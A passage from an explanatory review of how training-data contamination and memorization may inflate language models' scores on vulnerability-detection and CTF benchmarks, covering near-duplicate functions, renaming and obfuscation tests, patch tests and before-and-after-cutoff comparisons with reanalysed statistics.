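All the models started at chance, which is 25% here, and all of them gained. The gains were still there, and about as large, when Singh reworded the tasks. They are modest considering that the training data repeated each fact dozens of times. If a model either recalls a fact or guesses, a gain of 10.7 points means that it recalled about 14% of the facts. (Singh also scaled down the effect of the added training, so the exact sizes depend on that choice.)

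The models in CWE-Trace therefore had room to improve through memorization but didn't, most likely because they had memorized very little. Zibaeirad and Vieira mention that in a balanced check on the fine-tuning data, accuracy was near chance even on examples used for training, so seeing those examples again in a test wouldn't help the models. The researchers had trained them for about one pass using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. CodeT5+ was trained for ten passes and learned almost all of its training examples.

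The two studies are compatible. Leaked answers raise scores a lot when a model has learned them, and one light pass over noisy data may not be enough to teach them. CWE-Trace doesn't show what happens in a stronger model that has learned the same CVEs from many sources.

### Near-copies

Measuring overlap by CVE exaggerates contamination, but searching only for exact copies of test functions can miss it, because many functions are near-copies of others. For example, Henson's commit fixed two near-copies, `tls1_process_heartbeat` and `dtls1_process_heartbeat`. If a dataset builder splits functions at random, one can land in the training set and the other in the test set, and a search for identical text wouldn't connect them.

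In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) looked for near-copies in four datasets. Some were the same function from successive versions of a project. Others were similar functions within a file, or functions that programmers had copied and renamed. Two of the six projects in one dataset, D2A, share much of their code because one began as a copy of the other.

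The researchers trained LineVul, a detection model that shares its name with the dataset, and tested it with and without the test cases that had near-copies in the training set. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Functions with a near-copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
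| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

On D2A, removing the copies cut the share of vulnerable functions the model found from 63% to 5%. On Big-Vul, removing them made no difference, perhaps because most functions there are safe and the model could classify them correctly without having seen a copy. The number of copies alone is therefore not enough to tell how much a score is inflated. The Devign result also suggests that the supposedly leak-free baseline in the CodeT5+ experiment was already slightly inflated.

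The effect can be larger when the model has to write the fix. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined a dataset used to train and test VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable functions. They suspected a problem because some of its repairs needed information that appeared only in the corrected code. The dataset merges two older collections that contain many of the same functions, and about half of the distinct test samples were also in the training set. VulRepair produced exactly the human fix in 40.4% of cases, but only 13.2% after Yadav and Wilson removed the shared samples from the test set. By the formula above, the model must have matched the human fix on roughly two thirds of the shared samples.

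They also found 127 more copies that a simple search had missed because the two versions were labeled with different weakness classes. Removing those as well lowered the score to 10.3%. The drop is small, and scores varied a lot between training runs, but it suggests that a copy can reveal the answer even when its weakness class is wrong. This is another reason to doubt the 84% estimate for CWE-Trace.

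Wrong labels can make memorization look like skill. Croft and colleagues checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset and found that the label was right for 80% in Devign, 54% in Big-Vul and 29% in D2A. If a safe function is labelled vulnerable in both the training and the test set, a model that memorized the label scores higher on that function than one that analyzes the code correctly.

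Testing a model on a different dataset doesn't guarantee that the test cases are new to it, because datasets draw on the same projects. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul. It therefore introduced a new test set, BenchVul, with any overlap with the training data removed. The accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model, fell from 0.776 on Big-Vul, which it was trained on, to 0.519 on BenchVul.

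Near-copies probably don't explain much of that drop, since removing them from Big-Vul had no effect on LineVul. The model may have learned quirks of the dataset instead, and the two test sets may differ in difficulty. When the same researchers trained UniXcoder on TitanVul, a dataset they had cleaned, the model was more accurate on BenchVul (0.767) than on held-out TitanVul cases (0.584). Leakage can't explain that rise, so the gap between two test sets isn't a reliable measure of how much leakage inflates a score.

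## Do models still find the bug when the code is renamed or altered?

If a model answers from memory, something in the prompt must have triggered that memory. In *CheckerBench*, it was mostly the names in the code. A tester can therefore look for inflated scores by changing whatever might trigger a memory, keeping the flaw, and comparing the model's scores on the altered and original code. Edits that leave the program's behavior and its flaw intact are called meaning-preserving changes. Because both scores come from the same flaws, this comparison avoids one problem with comparing old CVEs to new ones, which is that the new ones may be harder.

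### Ways to disguise Heartbleed

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible changes into three groups. Layout changes affect names, comments, spacing and the choice between equivalent statements. Data flow changes affect how the program stores values, for example by splitting one variable into several. Control flow changes rearrange the order in which the code runs. The most extreme of these is virtualization, which translates the program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them.

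Here are the decisive Heartbleed lines in their original form, then with neutral names, then with the copying restructured as well:

```c
/* original */
n2s(p, payload);
pl = p;
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);

/* renamed */
f1(v1, v2);
v3 = v1;
memcpy(v4, v3, v2);

/* renamed and restructured */
v2 = (v1[0] << 8) | v1[1];
v1 += 2;
v3 = v1;
for (i = 0; i < v2; i++)
    v4[i] = v3[i];
```

All three versions take a length from the message and copy that many bytes without checking the length. `memcpy` keeps its name in the second version because it belongs to the C standard library.

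Such edits are easy to get wrong. The loop `while (v2--) *v4++ = *v3++;` copies the same bytes, but it also changes `v2`, which the function later uses to set the length of its reply, so the server might no longer leak anything. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 published changes that were supposed to preserve meaning and found that 23 didn't. If an edit removes the flaw, a model that correctly finds nothing wrong will lose points, and the loss will look like a sign of memorization.

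*Beyond True or False* (2026) guarded against this. Two of its authors marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept them fixed while applying 26 kinds of change to the rest. The tests used 100 small programs from the Juliet suite, because real CVEs involve too many connected functions and files to alter safely by machine. This difficulty is probably one reason there is so little evidence of this kind about famous CVEs.

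### Finding flaws in renamed code

In 2023, researchers built VJBench-trans, an early collection of real Java vulnerabilities with renamed identifiers and some restructured code. *LLMSecCode* (2024) used it to test models on 46 vulnerabilities, each in its original and its transformed version. But these tests measure repair, and the original prompts told the model which lines were vulnerable, so the results reveal little about whether a model could have found the flaw itself. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) points out that even a slightly wrong line number could prevent a correct repair.

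*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested detection directly, with eight models and 228 code samples. Even the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and PaLM2, could give wrong answers in 26% of cases when functions or variables were renamed, and in 17% when library functions were added. The models also gave inconsistent answers generally, so some of those errors may not have been caused by the changes.

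Li and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 565 files with known flaws. They had GPT-4o alter the files, then gave them to 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o itself. A model succeeded if its report included the right type of vulnerability. These are the average success rates across the 15 models (Solidity is a language for programs that run on a blockchain):

| Files | Original | Renamed | Comments removed |
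|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity (128) | 58% | 53% | 59% |
| C++ (84) | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| C (143) | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| Python (210) | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Renaming caused a drop of at most 5 points, and removing comments caused none. The 3-point drop on the C files is the most relevant to published CVEs because those files come from PrimeVul. Heavier changes caused larger drops. Virtualization cut DeepSeek-R1's success rate on C++ from 24% to 5%, but most human reviewers would also miss bugs in virtualized code, so that drop isn't evidence of memorization.

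The averages hide many changes in both directions. Models missed some flaws they had found in the original code, and found others only after the code had changed. Memory can't explain the gains. Some may come from removing misleading names. In Heartbleed, for example, the variable `payload` holds a length, and calling it `stated_length` would make the flaw easier to see. A model might also report more problems when the code confuses it, and if every file is vulnerable, the extra reports can only help its score. The detector in *LLMxCPG* (2025) showed a similar pattern on PrimeVul, where its recall rose and its precision fell after meaning-preserving changes.

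Smaller models trained specifically for detection can be more fragile. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), negating the conditions of `if` statements lowered performance by 15.8% on average. But one of the models, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across four kinds of restructuring.

### A rewritten test set beside the original

*LLM4Vuln* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rewrote its whole test set to keep models from recognizing it. GPT-4.1 changed the function names, variable names and comments, but not the statements. For Solidity, the paper also reports results on the unaltered code, which consists of 51 vulnerable and 51 safe functions from projects audited between August 2023 and January 2024.

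Rewriting the functions made little difference to the models' scores. With a plain prompt and some surrounding code, the six models' pooled F1 was 0.195 on the unaltered functions and 0.184 on the rewritten ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, F1 was slightly higher on the rewritten functions, at 0.245 against 0.235.

GPT-4.1 looks like an exception, since its F1 fell from 0.109 to 0.043 with the plain prompt. But the actual number of functions involved is tiny. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tests three times, and every count they report is a multiple of three, so the repeats seem to have given identical results. Dividing by three gives the number of vulnerable functions, out of 51, for which each model named the right type of flaw:

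| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Unaltered | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 9 | 8 |
| Phi-3 | October 2023 | 10 | 10 |
| o4-mini | May 2024 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | June 2024 | 15 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | November 2024 | 27 | 29 |

GPT-4.1's apparent collapse is a loss of three functions. Llama-3 lost one, which it couldn't have memorized because its training data ends before the first of these audits. The four models with training cutoffs after the last audit lost a net three out of 204. These numbers show no sign of memorization, but they are too small to rule out a modest effect.

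The comparison is also missing for the benchmark's 46 Java and 50 C or C++ flaws from 2013 to 2022, because Sun and colleagues published only the results on rewritten code. It would be most useful for these flaws, since they are much more likely to be described in the models' training data.

### Security puzzles in 24 versions

Capture-the-flag challenges are easier to alter safely, because the tester can check that the known solution still works. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Evolve-CTF that turns one Python challenge into 24 equivalent versions, including the original. They applied it to 16 challenges: 14 from the Intercode benchmark, which draws on picoCTF, and two from Cybench, another public collection. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some ran at two reasoning settings, which made 13 configurations,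 and each configuration attempted every version five times.

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| One kind of insertion (useless loops, conditions, functions or comments) | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four kinds of insertion | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated with the tool PyObfuscator | 28.4% |

Renaming alone lowered scores by less than one point, so the models can't have relied much on the original names. But the challenges were easy. Honarvar and colleagues chose ones that slightly older models could solve reliably, because scores can't drop on a challenge that no model can solve. Three of the 16 require little more than running the supplied program, so a model can solve them without having memorized anything. A model that had memorized a flag could also submit it for all 24 versions, since the flag doesn't change.

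The large drops at the bottom of the table mostly reflect extra work. PyObfuscator encrypts the program's text strings and compresses its code, so the model has to unpack the program before reading it. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. With all four kinds of insertion, the models used about twice as many tool commands as on the originals, many of them to search for the relevant lines.

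Renaming seemed to matter more when the code was full of junk, lowering the solve rate from 64.0% to 55.7%, although the confidence intervals overlap. A plausible reason is that meaningful names help a model find the important lines, which would be a legitimate use of names rather than memorization.

### Renaming the challenge instead of the code

Benkraouda and colleagues left the programs alone and changed the text around them. They renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, then reran Claude Opus 4.7, Codex and GPT-5 on the challenges that each had originally solved. On picoCTF no model lost more than 5 points. The losses on NYU-CTF were larger:

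| Model | New name | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −7.7 points | −7.7 points |
| Codex | −18.8 points | −12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | −30.0 points | −25.0 points |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models depend partly on surface cues but that most of their solutions involve real analysis. The claim about surface cues may be too strong. Each model was tested only on challenges it had already solved, so it started at 100%, and it got one new attempt at each. Some of the first successes were probably lucky, so the score would have dropped even if the challenges had not been altered. The right baseline would be a second run on the unaltered challenges. The samples are also small. Codex's 18.8-point drop probably represents 3 challenges out of 16.

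The pattern doesn't fit memorization either. The same models had reproduced all or part of some picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone, but almost none from NYU-CTF, so if memorization caused the drops, they should be larger on picoCTF. NYU-CTF is the harder set, so a model is less likely to repeat a success there, which would explain the results without memorization.

### Names are also honest clues

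Programmers choose names to tell readers what code does, so removing them makes analysis harder even for a model that has never seen the code. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognized that a Python class implemented the game Minesweeper, but with the names removed it could only describe the code line by line. Its average score for summarizing classes like this fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Names also help security reviewers, since a variable called `length_from_client` is an obvious thing to check.

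*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names can confuse humans as well as models, and the humans presumably hadn't memorized the programs. It also found that models trained for reasoning do better than others. But Li and colleagues found that reasoning models were more sensitive to obfuscation, so it isn't clear whether newer models will be harder to confuse.

The choice of new names therefore matters, because placeholders like `v1` remove useful clues about what the code does, and misleading names can confuse the model. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept wrong names in its output even when the same response showed that it understood the code. A better test of memorization replaces each name with a different but equally informative one, as *CheckerBench* tried to do. For example, `tls1_process_heartbeat`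 could become `answer_keepalive_request`.

Names can still trigger memorized answers. Le and colleagues asked models to predict the output of public test programs, using new inputs that changed the correct outputs, and counted how often a model gave the old output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names that were hard to tell apart, and twice with misleading names. This is better evidence of memorization than a drop in score, because a model that recalls the answer gives the old output, while one that analyzes the code correctly gives the new one.

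A score that doesn't drop after renaming is ambiguous too, because the model may still recognize the code from clues that renaming leaves in place. Error messages can name the project. The function containing the Heartbleed bug builds a reply from a three-byte header, a copy of the payload and 16 bytes of padding. Few other functions do that, so a model could recognize it from those numbers even if every name were changed.

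### Comparing the drop on old and new code

A tester can estimate how much of a drop comes from losing honest clues by also renaming code that the model can't have memorized, because it became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Calling that code "new" and the possibly memorized code "old":

estimated inflation = (old original − old renamed) − (new original − new renamed)

Suppose renaming lowers a model's score from 60 to 45 on the old code and from 40 to 32 on the new code. Memory can't have caused the 8-point drop on the new code, so 8 points is the estimated effect of losing legitimate clues in the names. The other 7 points of the 15-point drop on the old code are the estimated inflation from memory. Comparing scores on the original old and new code would give a gap of 20 points, but some of that gap could exist because the new flaws are harder to find.

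The subtraction assumes that losing honest clues lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points, but it might instead lower them by the same proportion. The score on the new code fell by a fifth, from 40 to 32. If honest performance on the old code also fell by a fifth, a renamed score of 45 would correspond to about 56 before renaming, which leaves only 4 points of inflation. The two groups therefore need similar original scores or, failing that, similar projects, weakness classes and naming quality.

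The method also needs many cases. Suppose each group has 100 flaws. In the old group, renaming turns 20 successes into failures and 5 failures into successes. In the new group, those numbers are 14 and 6. The drops are again 15 and 8 points, but the standard error of the 7-point difference is about 6.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 flaws per group and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Studies of renamed vulnerabilities rarely have that many cases. *LLM4Vuln* comes close to this design by including a model with an early cutoff, but its results cover only 51 cases.

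### Testing the patched version

The patch test pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version, which changes the correct answer instead of preserving it. A model that only recognizes a famous function is likely to flag the patched version too.

But a model can flag both versions without recognizing the code. Sun and colleagues paired each of their 46 Java flaws with a patched or otherwise safe version. With the plain prompt and surrounding code, GPT-4.1 flagged 15 of the 46 vulnerable versions and 15 of the safe ones. o4-mini flagged 37 vulnerable versions and 35 safe ones, while Phi-3 and Llama-3 flagged everything. The models couldn't tell safe code from vulnerable code, and they probably weren't recognizing famous functions, because all of this code had been renamed.

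The patch test therefore works better when combined with renaming. If a model flags the patched heartbeat function under its original name but clears it under an equally informative new one, it probably recognized the original. If it flags the patched function under both names, it is probably missing the fix or flagging too much code in general. One pair of results is weak evidence, so a tester would need dozens of famous functions and a matching set of obscure ones.

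Passing the test isn't proof of analysis either, because a model may have memorized the fix. A tester can get around this with repairs that were never published. For example, the heartbeat function could limit the copy to the bytes that actually arrived, instead of dropping the message. That would break the protocol's rule but stop the leak. The tester could also add a check that looks like the real fix but doesn't work:

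```c
if (1 + 2 + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;             /* the stated length is missing from the sum */
```

This check drops messages that are too short to be valid, but it ignores the length the sender states. The 20-byte attack message described earlier would still get through. A model that associates a check like this with the patched version would call the function safe, though careful analysis would show it is still vulnerable.

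### Safe code that looks dangerous

The traps in *RealVuln* are a looser version of the patch test. Its Python projects are teaching and puzzle applications with 676 deliberate flaws, so models have probably read them along with published solutions. One trap is a login function that passes user input to a database query. It looks like SQL injection, but the database library handles the input safely.

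The traps catch a model that vaguely remembers a project as vulnerable and flags everything suspicious in it. But a model that has memorized a walkthrough listing the vulnerable lines can report exactly those lines and avoid every trap. Such walkthroughs exist, and the benchmark's answer key cites them as one of its sources of evidence.

*RealVuln* also notes that people wrote these projects before AI-generated code was common, and presents this as relevant to contamination. The timing shows that the tested models didn't write the code, but older public code is more likely to be memorized because it has had more time to enter training data.

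The main score makes the traps almost irrelevant. *RealVuln* ranks scanners by F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times as much weight as precision. Suppose a scanner finds 338 of the 676 flaws and raises 95 false alarms, none of them on traps. Its F3 is 51.9 out of 100. If it also fell for all 120 traps, its F3 would drop by only about one point, to 50.9. Remembering another 68 flaws, a tenth of the total, would raise it by about 10 points. (The authors also sell the scanner that ranks first by F3. By F1, which weights precision and recall equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first.)

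## Do scores drop on vulnerabilities disclosed after training?

A model can't have memorized an answer first published after its training data ended. If it scores much better on vulnerabilities disclosed before its knowledge cutoff than on later ones, memorization may be part of the reason. Researchers call this comparison a temporal split. It requires only a disclosure date for each vulnerability and a cutoff date for each model, without access to the training data or changes to the code.

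### Building the split

The tester sorts the cases separately for each model. A flaw disclosed in September 2024 goes into the "after" group for GPT-4.1, whose training cutoff is June 2024, but into the "before" group for Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff is March 2025. If the two groups are equally hard, the "before" score minus the "after" score is the estimated inflation.

Luck alone will produce some gap, so researchers usually add a significance test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model's true success rate were the same in both groups. By convention, a gap is significant if p is below 0.05. A higher p means that luck could explain the gap, but it doesn't show that the true gap is zero. With few recent cases, p can be high even when the inflation is large. A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives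 the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

### CyberGym before and after the cutoff

Wang and colleagues split CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities in this way for four models. Each model ran as an agent that could use a command line, and its task was to write a crashing input from a description of the flaw and the unpatched code. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The paper reports the success rates and p-values, and the last column follows from its counts:

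| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | −0.6 (−7.7 to 6.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | 4.1 (0.0 to 8.2) |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | −0.2 (−5.4 to 5.0) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.4) |

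Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, but none of the differences was significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect on CyberGym.

The interval for GPT-4.1 shows how little the test can rule out. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

SE = √(0.0974 × 0.9026/1365 + 0.0563 × 0.9437/142) ≈ 0.021

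The interval is the observed drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 4.1 ± 4.1 points. At the bottom of that range, memory adds nothing to GPT-4.1's score. At the top, it accounts for more than four fifths of the model's successes on old flaws. (This formula is rough when there are only eight successes. A method better suited to small counts gives about −1 to 7 points, which leads to the same conclusion.)

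Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 142 recent cases. If GPT-4.1's true success rate fell by half after the cutoff, a test with these sample sizes would find a significant difference only about half the time. Finding one 80% of the time would require roughly 290 recent cases.

GPT-4.1's drop could also be due to chance. If four independent models had no inflation, there would still be about a 43% chance that at least one would show a p-value of 0.13 or lower. o4-mini, which has the same number of cases on each side of its cutoff, showed no drop, so the newer flaws don't seem to be harder for every model. But o4-mini had only four successes in its recent group, so its result is weak evidence.

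At level 0, CyberGym's hardest setting, the agent gets the code but no description of the flaw, so memory should help more than at other levels. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the target flaws overall at this level, and 5 of the 142 disclosed after its cutoff, which is also 3.5%. With only five successes in the later group, this is mild evidence that memorization did not inflate the overall score.

The "before" and "after" groups differ in source as well as date. CyberGym took 1,368 of its cases from ARVO, an existing collection that covers flaws found by Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz up to July 2024. Wang and colleagues gathered the 139 newer cases themselves. These must make up almost all of the 142 cases in GPT-4.1's "after" group, so any difference in how the two groups were collected would look like an effect of the training cutoff.

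The split is also weak evidence about famous CVEs. CyberGym covers memory errors disclosed since 2017, so it excludes Heartbleed and Shellshock, which date from 2014, and Log4Shell, which isn't a memory error. Even if a benchmark included some famous flaws, memorizing them would have little effect on a model's average score. If a model had memorized 5% of the old cases, and this raised its success rate on them from 10% to 60%, its score on all the old cases would rise by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 percentage points, well inside the margin of error here.

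Wang and colleagues also argue that reproducing a flaw takes complex reasoning that isn't available in public text, and they cite the low scores as support. The argument is reasonable for level 1, where the prompt already describes the flaw and its approximate location. But low scores don't show where the successes came from, since a model that solves a tenth of the cases could still have relied on memory for many of those.

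### Splits in which newer cases look easier

*JavaVulBench* is a collection of about 30,600 Java methods from real projects. In one of its two temporal comparisons, the researchers fine-tuned small models on CVEs from before 2023 and tested them on CVEs from July 2023 onward. UniXcoder's F1 was 0.171, compared with 0.446 when the researchers split the data at random. CodeBERT's fell from 0.422 to zero because it classified every method as safe. Part of the drop occurs because a random split lets methods from the same project appear in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept projects separate but ignored dates, UniXcoder scored 0.298. But DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored almost the same on the temporal split (0.335) as on the random one (0.341).

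The other comparison is about what large models absorbed before anyone tested them. The researchers gave eight models the same 200 methods and calculated F1 twice, once for all the methods and once for those disclosed after the model's cutoff. These are the results for the four that the paper treats as strongest:

| Model | Cutoff | F1, all cases | F1, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
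| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

The paper says that all four models did better on the newer cases, but its figures show that DeepSeek-V3 did worse. The paper suggests that the older CVEs may be harder.

Comparing the newer cases with all cases, instead of with only the older ones, understates any gap. About 59% of the full temporal test set predates Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. If the sample has the same mix and F1 behaves roughly like an average, the model's F1 on the older cases was about 0.42, so the gap is closer to 0.06 than 0.04.

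But a gap of either size could be due to chance. About 17% of the methods in the whole dataset are vulnerable. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4's post-cutoff group would contain around 80 methods, about 14 of them vulnerable. One more correct detection would then raise F1 by about 0.05. The full test set has 4,945 methods from after the model's cutoff. The researchers used a small sample to save money, but drawing more of it from the newer methods would have made the comparison much stronger.

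Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash to help decide which vulnerabilities an organization should fix first. For each of 384 CVEs, the models judged whether attackers were already exploiting it, whether they could automate an attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how badly it could affect the organization's mission and people's wellbeing. Half the CVEs were published before August 2023 and half after November 2023, leaving a gap around the models' cutoffs.

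The average F1 was 0.393 on the older CVEs and 0.437 on the newer ones (p = 0.075; 95% interval for the difference, −0.005 to 0.093). Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the models scored lower on the older CVEs because they had been trained on outdated and conflicting reports about them. A vulnerability's record changes as attackers develop exploits and vendors release patches, so a model may have memorized an early assessment that is now wrong. For a newer CVE, the model has only the information in the prompt.

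The study doesn't test this explanation, and one of its results suggests that the two groups differ in other ways. The right answer to the mission question depends on the kind of organization in the prompt, so memory of the CVE shouldn't matter. Yet Gemini did worse on that question for the newer CVEs with all 12 prompt styles. The significance test is also doubtful because it treats the 144 combinations of model, prompt style and question as independent observations. They all use the same 384 CVEs, so a different sample might shift all the scores together.

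There is better evidence that memories of old CVEs can mislead a newer model. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), security experts checked how four models explained their verdicts on 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. All the flaws were use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE or a known fix, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge in only 2% of its responses.

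In one case Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version of a Linux function and cited CVE-2019-6974. A model that recognizes a function without analyzing it would do the same, and it would score well on a benchmark with few patched functions. Hu and colleagues count the citation as an error because they class that CVE as a mistake in counting references to an object, not a use-after-free, but a wrong count can cause a use-after-free by making a program release memory too early.

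### Tests that use only new cases

Some researchers check that their method still works on recent vulnerabilities. This shows that a model can succeed without having seen the answers, but it doesn't measure how much memorization inflates scores unless the results are compared with those on an equally hard set of older cases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (a different team from CyberGym's) did this with CodeLlama-13B in *ANVIL*. Their tool hides one line of code at a time, has the model fill it in, and flags the line as suspicious if the model's version differs from the original. Memorization could help the tool find flaws, because a model that has memorized the patched code will fill in the fix, which differs from the vulnerable line. It could also hide them, because a model that has memorized the vulnerable code will reproduce the faulty line.

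One test of the tool used 100 CVEs published between December 31, 2023 and April 20, 2024, after the model's cutoff. The chance that it rated a random vulnerable line as more suspicious than a random harmless one was 68.6%, compared with 61.8% on PrimeVul. But the newer functions were shorter, averaging 76 lines instead of 141. On a measure that adjusts for length, the tool did slightly worse on the new set, with the first vulnerable line appearing 22% of the way down its list of suspects, compared with 18% on PrimeVul.

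Hu and colleagues tested six models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, on two public datasets and 269 newly collected pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The models had to record each step of their reasoning, such as where the program releases a piece of memory, and a tool checked for steps that contradicted the code or each other. The rate of reasoning errors did not differ significantly between CVEs disclosed before and after the models' training.

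That result is weak evidence about whether scores are inflated, because reasoning errors in the same study were about as common in correct verdicts as in wrong ones. A model could therefore get many more verdicts right on old CVEs, through memory or otherwise, without any change in its rate of reasoning errors.

Xiong and Zhang tested whether an agent can filter out false alarms. They ran CodeQL, a code-scanning tool, on five C and C++ projects and sampled 50 of its alerts. Two people labeled the alerts and judged 28 to be real problems and 22 to be false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the agent program SWE-agent, identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem, for an F1 score of 95.5%.

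A good reason to trust this result is that Xiong and Zhang created the labels themselves, so the model can't have seen them in training. They call the test free of contamination because each project version contained a vulnerability fixed between January and March 2026, at least ten months after the model's cutoff. That reason is weaker, because the alerts didn't have to involve that vulnerability and much of the code they pointed to could have been years old.

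They had no matching set of older alerts. The closest comparison is their test on 50 alerts from Java projects with older, well-known vulnerabilities:

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Older Java alerts, F1 | Newer C and C++ alerts, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| With SWE-agent | 70.6% | 95.5% |
| Single prompt, no tools | 69.1% | 51.6% |

The agent scored 25 points higher on the newer set, while the same model without tools scored 17 points lower. Contamination can't easily explain both changes, but differences between the two sets of alerts can. For example, many of the newer alerts required the agent to look in other files. When the researchers prevented this, its accuracy on the newer set fell from 96% to 44%.

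### What a disclosure date leaves out

Vulnerable code is usually older than its CVE, as Heartbleed's was, so it may appear many times in a model's training data even if the flaw was reported after training. A temporal split therefore tests only whether a model benefits from training on text about the flaw, and doesn't detect any benefit from training on the code itself.

Information about a vulnerability can appear before its official date, since open-source projects often publish a fix before the CVE entry exists. If the fix came out in May, the model's cutoff was in June and the CVE followed in July, the split would count the vulnerability as new even though the model might have read the fix. This raises the "after" score and makes inflation look smaller than it is.

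Training cutoffs are also vague. Sun and colleagues listed June 2024 for DeepSeek-R1, while *JavaVulBench* lists July 2024 for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. R1's cutoff can't be earlier than V3's, so at least one of the dates is wrong or refers to something else. A developer may also add newer text in later stages of training. Al Haddad and colleagues avoided some of these errors by leaving out the cases closest to the cutoff. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no drop on newer Linux CVEs, but they used one dividing date for models with very different cutoffs.

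Even with an exact cutoff, the "before" group mixes flaws people had years to write about, such as one from 2018, with flaws disclosed only days before the cutoff. If memory matters, scores should fall gradually as disclosure dates approach the cutoff, then stay level. Plotting success against disclosure date would show this pattern better than a single before-and-after comparison, but it would need even more cases.

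The difficulty of the cases can also change over time. In CyberGym, agents succeeded on only about 10% of flaws whose known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, and did best when it was shorter than 10. Agents would therefore score lower on a set of recent flaws with more long inputs, even if memory made no difference. Newer cases can also be easier. Al Haddad and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which some models completed newer code better than older code. The suggested reason is that AI systems now write much of the new code, which other models can easily predict.

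An older model can serve as a control to help separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorization. Suppose a new model scores 50% on older flaws and 38% on newer ones, while a model with a training cutoff before both groups scores 20% and 15%. Memorization can't explain the older model's drop, so the newer flaws are probably harder. If difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same proportion, a quarter, the new model should score 37.5% on the newer flaws. It scores about that, so there is no sign that memorization inflated its score on the older ones. If difficulty instead lowers both scores by the same 5 points, 7 points of the new model's 12-point drop remain unexplained. The choice between these assumptions matters less when the models have similar ability, but a model old enough to serve as a control is usually much weaker.

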